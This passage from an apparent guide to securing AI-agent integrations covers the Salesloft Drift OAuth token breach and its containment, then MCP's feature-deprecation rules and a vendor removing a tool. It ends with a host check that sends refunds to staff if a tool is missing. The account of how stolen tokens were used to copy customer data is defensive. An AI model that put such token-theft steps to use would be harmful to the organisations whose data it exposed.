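| 22 March | The intrusion begins |
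| March to June | The attacker has access to Salesloft's GitHub account and downloads code, and later takes the tokens from Drift's cloud systems |
| 8 to 18 August | The attacker uses the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all of Drift's Salesforce tokens |
| 28 August | Google confirms that the attacker also stole tokens for Drift's email function; it revokes them and disconnects Drift from Google Workspace |
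| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |
| 7 September | Salesforce reconnects Salesloft's main product |
| 16 September | Drift returns, with its remaining integrations to follow |

Revocation came 12 days after the first theft from Salesforce and two days after the last known one, so it blocked further access but did not interrupt any known theft. Drift went offline 16 days later. By early September, 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them, according to The Hacker News (2025). The security company SOCRadar puts the total at more than 700 organisations.

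Salesloft could cancel the OAuth tokens centrally, but not the API keys that some customers had created in other services. Each of those customers had to revoke its own keys, service by service. The shop should therefore record where every credential was issued and who can cancel it.

Cancelling Drift's credentials was not enough either, because the attacker had searched the stolen records for passwords and cloud-access keys. Customers had to look for such secrets in their own data and replace them.

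The attacker deleted the query jobs, but Salesforce's logs survived and helped with that search. Salesloft also published the network addresses that Drift normally used, so a successful login with a Drift token from any other address was suspect. Accepting the tokens only from those addresses could have blocked much of the theft, though it would not have stopped an attacker working from inside Drift's own systems.

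Customers couldn't rely on being told they were affected. The software company Elastic received no notice but investigated and found that the breach had exposed one email account. The human-resources software company Workday learned of the problem on 23 August. It disconnected the app, invalidated Drift's tokens and started removing related integrations, while investigating and checking which of its vendors used Drift.

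As a precaution, Salesforce also disconnected Salesloft's main sales product, which had shown no sign of compromise. The product kept working with the last data it had received. Before Salesloft restored the link for a customer, its staff helped reconcile the records that had changed on each side. Old data may be good enough for planning sales calls, but it is dangerous for refunds, because the shop could pay the same refund twice if it relied on yesterday's balance. The shop's fallback therefore has to use live payment records.

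### Planned removal and MCP's twelve months

A supplier can plan the removal of a function that is merely outdated. Under Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026), a deprecated feature stays in the specification, but new software should not adopt it and existing software should migrate. The feature must stay for at least twelve months after the release that first marks it as deprecated, and it becomes eligible for removal in the first release after that period. Its designers must also document how to migrate or state that nobody needs to.

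The July 2026 MCP specification deprecated *Logging*, through which servers send log messages to the host. The feature must remain for at least twelve months, until 28 July 2027. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) schedules releases for every March and September. The earliest removal is therefore 28 September 2027, fourteen months after the deprecation. For urgent security reasons, the policy allows ninety days instead of twelve months, according to the API company Zuplo. The July 2026 release also deleted sessions and the opening handshake without deprecating them first.

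Even ninety days is far too long in an emergency, since the Drift attacker copied data for only about ten days. The policy also covers features of the specification, not individual servers. Removing a feature from the specification doesn't shut down a server that offers it or revoke a stolen token, and the policy keeps the feature available until it is removed.

The policy also does not stop a vendor from removing its own tools. Asana accidentally deleted the task-creation tool from the older version of its server, and its staff apologised in the forum thread *create_task missing from Claude connector (MCP) as of today*. Asana later shut that version down. Dust, a platform for building agents, told its users in *Asana MCP update* that their agents would have no access to Asana until the users reconnected it.

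The shop's host, which already checks tool definitions against their approved hashes, can also detect when a tool is missing. If the refund tool is missing, refunds go to staff, and the model may not substitute another tool with a similar name. In its agreement with the vendor, the shop can ask for twelve months' notice of planned removals and keep the right to disconnect at once.
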